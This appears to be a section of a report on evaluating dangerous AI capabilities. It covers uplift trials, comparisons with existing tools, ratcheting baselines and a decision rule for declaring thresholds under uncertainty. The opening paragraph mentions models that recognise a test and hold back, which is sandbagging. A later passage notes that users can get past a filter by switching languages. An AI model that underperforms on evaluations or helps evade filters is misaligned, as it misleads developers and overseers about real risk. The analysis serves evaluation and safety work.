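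The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is false if a model recognises a test and holds back throughout. In that case, a thousand answers that show no dangerous capability may provide little more evidence than a single one. Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise tests more often.

### From groups of people to kinds of user

In the perception cases, averages hid large gaps between groups of people. Koenecke and colleagues, for example, found word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. With dangerous capabilities, the important differences are more likely to be between subjects, languages and levels of skill. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that 68.8% of the AI group kept a cell culture alive to the required standard, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions,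 the gap was 17 points and statistically significant. On a task that required choosing the right pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong answers and the AI group had no such lead. An average over both tasks would hide that the models were more useful for the cell culture task.

User skill could matter in the same way. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the benefit of AI on the cell-culture task. But 84% of their participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience, so the trial could hardly show how much a trained biologist would gain.

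To find out whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, a developer should look at the people it helps most, rather than the group it serves worst, as a fairness evaluation would. Safeguards should be judged by their weakest point. If a filter works well in English but poorly in another language, a malicious user can switch languages. This argument extends the studies of accents and faces to a new setting, and confirming it would require separate tests in each language.

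### Uplift over existing tools

Matching an expert is often the wrong standard for judging whether a model is dangerous. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) instead defines capability thresholds "relative to existing tools". A model that outscores every virologist might add little danger if its users can't apply its answers, while a less knowledgeable model might help a beginner a great deal.

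Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a test of dangerous capabilities is in effect a test of a person and an AI system working together, and that testing the system alone would greatly underestimate the risk. The evidence for the second claim is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of biology questions that had expert scores, which a test of the models alone couldn't have shown. But the best models often scored higher alone than with a novice, so testing only the model can also overestimate what its current users can do.

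Developers also have to decide which tools count as existing. Reflection, Beam's developer, had a small group of novices write plans for reconstructing a virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, a model that was already available. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company wanted to know how much risk Beam would add. That is a sensible question, since someone who can't get help from Beam can still use Kimi K3. The trial was too small for statistically significant results, and it involved no laboratory work.

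McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing each model with the last can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which the comparison models become dangerous themselves. Suppose that a developer accepts any model that gives 1.2 times as much help as its predecessor. After five such steps, the total is

$$1.2^5 \approx 2.5$$

times the original help, although no single release looked alarming. Comparing every model with a fixed date as well, such as the tools of 2021 or 2023, would reveal the total.

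Matching experts is still the right test for some thresholds. For instance, one part of Anthropic's AI-research threshold requires models that could replace all the company's researchers, so models that only gave those researchers a large uplift would not meet it.

### When to act under uncertainty

A developer usually has to decide before it knows whether a model has crossed a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that it has. A missed crossing costs $C_M$, and a false declaration costs $C_F$. Waiting has an expected cost of $p \times C_M$, and declaring has an expected cost of $(1-p) \times C_F$. Declaring is the cheaper choice when

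$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a missed crossing is 20 times as bad as a false declaration, the right-hand side is 1/21, or about 5%. At a probability of 10%, the expected loss is 2 units from waiting and 0.9 from declaring, so the developer should declare. At 3%, it is 0.6 from waiting and 0.97 from declaring, so the developer should wait.

The rule is standard. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) states it for factory approvals, and Kaur gives the equivalent, in terms of odds, for releasing an AI model. The ratio of 20 is an assumption for the example.

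The rule explains why a developer can reasonably act when it "cannot rule out" a capability. A researcher should have strong evidence before announcing human parity, but a developer following this rule can act when the chance that its model is dangerous is only about one in 20. Most declarations made near that level will be false, so if Opus 4 didn't need its safeguards, that alone doesn't show that Anthropic decided badly.

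The calculation assumes that the safeguards prevent all of the harm. If they prevent only half of it, the ratio falls from 20 to about 10, and the developer should act when the probability is above about 9%.

### Objections to acting early

A developer can often apply the rule without knowing how harmful each mistake would be, because it needs only a rough ratio of the two harms. If missing a dangerous capability is 5 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability of that capability is above 17%. If it is 100 times as harmful, the threshold is 1%. People who disagree that widely about the ratio would still agree to act at 30% and to wait at 0.5%. They would disagree between 1% and 17%, where the hard cases probably are.

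The probability is uncertain too, and a developer could choose an estimate that suits it. Researchers can at least check how well people make such estimates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results of the laboratory trial. More surveys like this would show whose estimates a developer should trust, though predicting a trial's result is easier than predicting whether someone will use a model to build a weapon.

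Safeguards also burden people with honest purposes, such as a biologist whose questions a filter blocks. This burden is part of the harm done by a false declaration, and it varies by safeguard. If the ratio is 20 for a narrow filter, closer monitoring that does a tenth as much harm would be worthwhile at probabilities above 0.5%, while a ban on most biology questions that does ten times as much harm would be worthwhile only above 33%. A developer can therefore start with less burdensome measures and add stricter ones as the evidence grows. Giving verified researchers fuller access reduces the harm further.

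Repeated false alarms may lead people to take later warnings less seriously. If so, falsely declaring that a model has crossed a threshold does more harm than the unneeded filters and delays alone, and the developer should require a higher probability of a crossing before acting. The developer can limit this harm by saying in advance what evidence would lead it to lift the safeguards.

A more basic objection is that outsiders can't use the label "High" to follow what models can do if it can mean either "dangerous" or "not yet shown to be safe". Fortune's article on ChatGPT agent, for example, presented OpenAI's precaution as a finding. Developers could avoid this confusion by announcing separately whether they treat a threshold as crossed and whether they have shown that a model crossed it. The table applies this distinction to four decisions.

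| Decision | Treated as crossed | Shown to be crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biological weapons | May 2025 | No |
| ChatGPT agent, biological weapons | July 2025 | No |
| OpenAI's Astra, cyberattacks | August 2026 | September 2026, after further tests |
| Anthropic, AI research | November 2026 | No; the company relied on expected progress |

A developer needs less evidence to announce that it is treating a threshold as crossed than to announce that its model has crossed it. With a ratio of 20, a probability just above 5% justifies treating the threshold as crossed, but showing that the model crossed it requires a result that outsiders would find convincing. If the developer had made only the first announcement and a later trial found little uplift, it could lift its safeguards without having to withdraw a finding.

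A developer that has already paid for safeguards has less reason to pay for the tests that would show whether its model has reached the threshold. To counter this, it could commit to a date for further testing when it first announces the safeguards.
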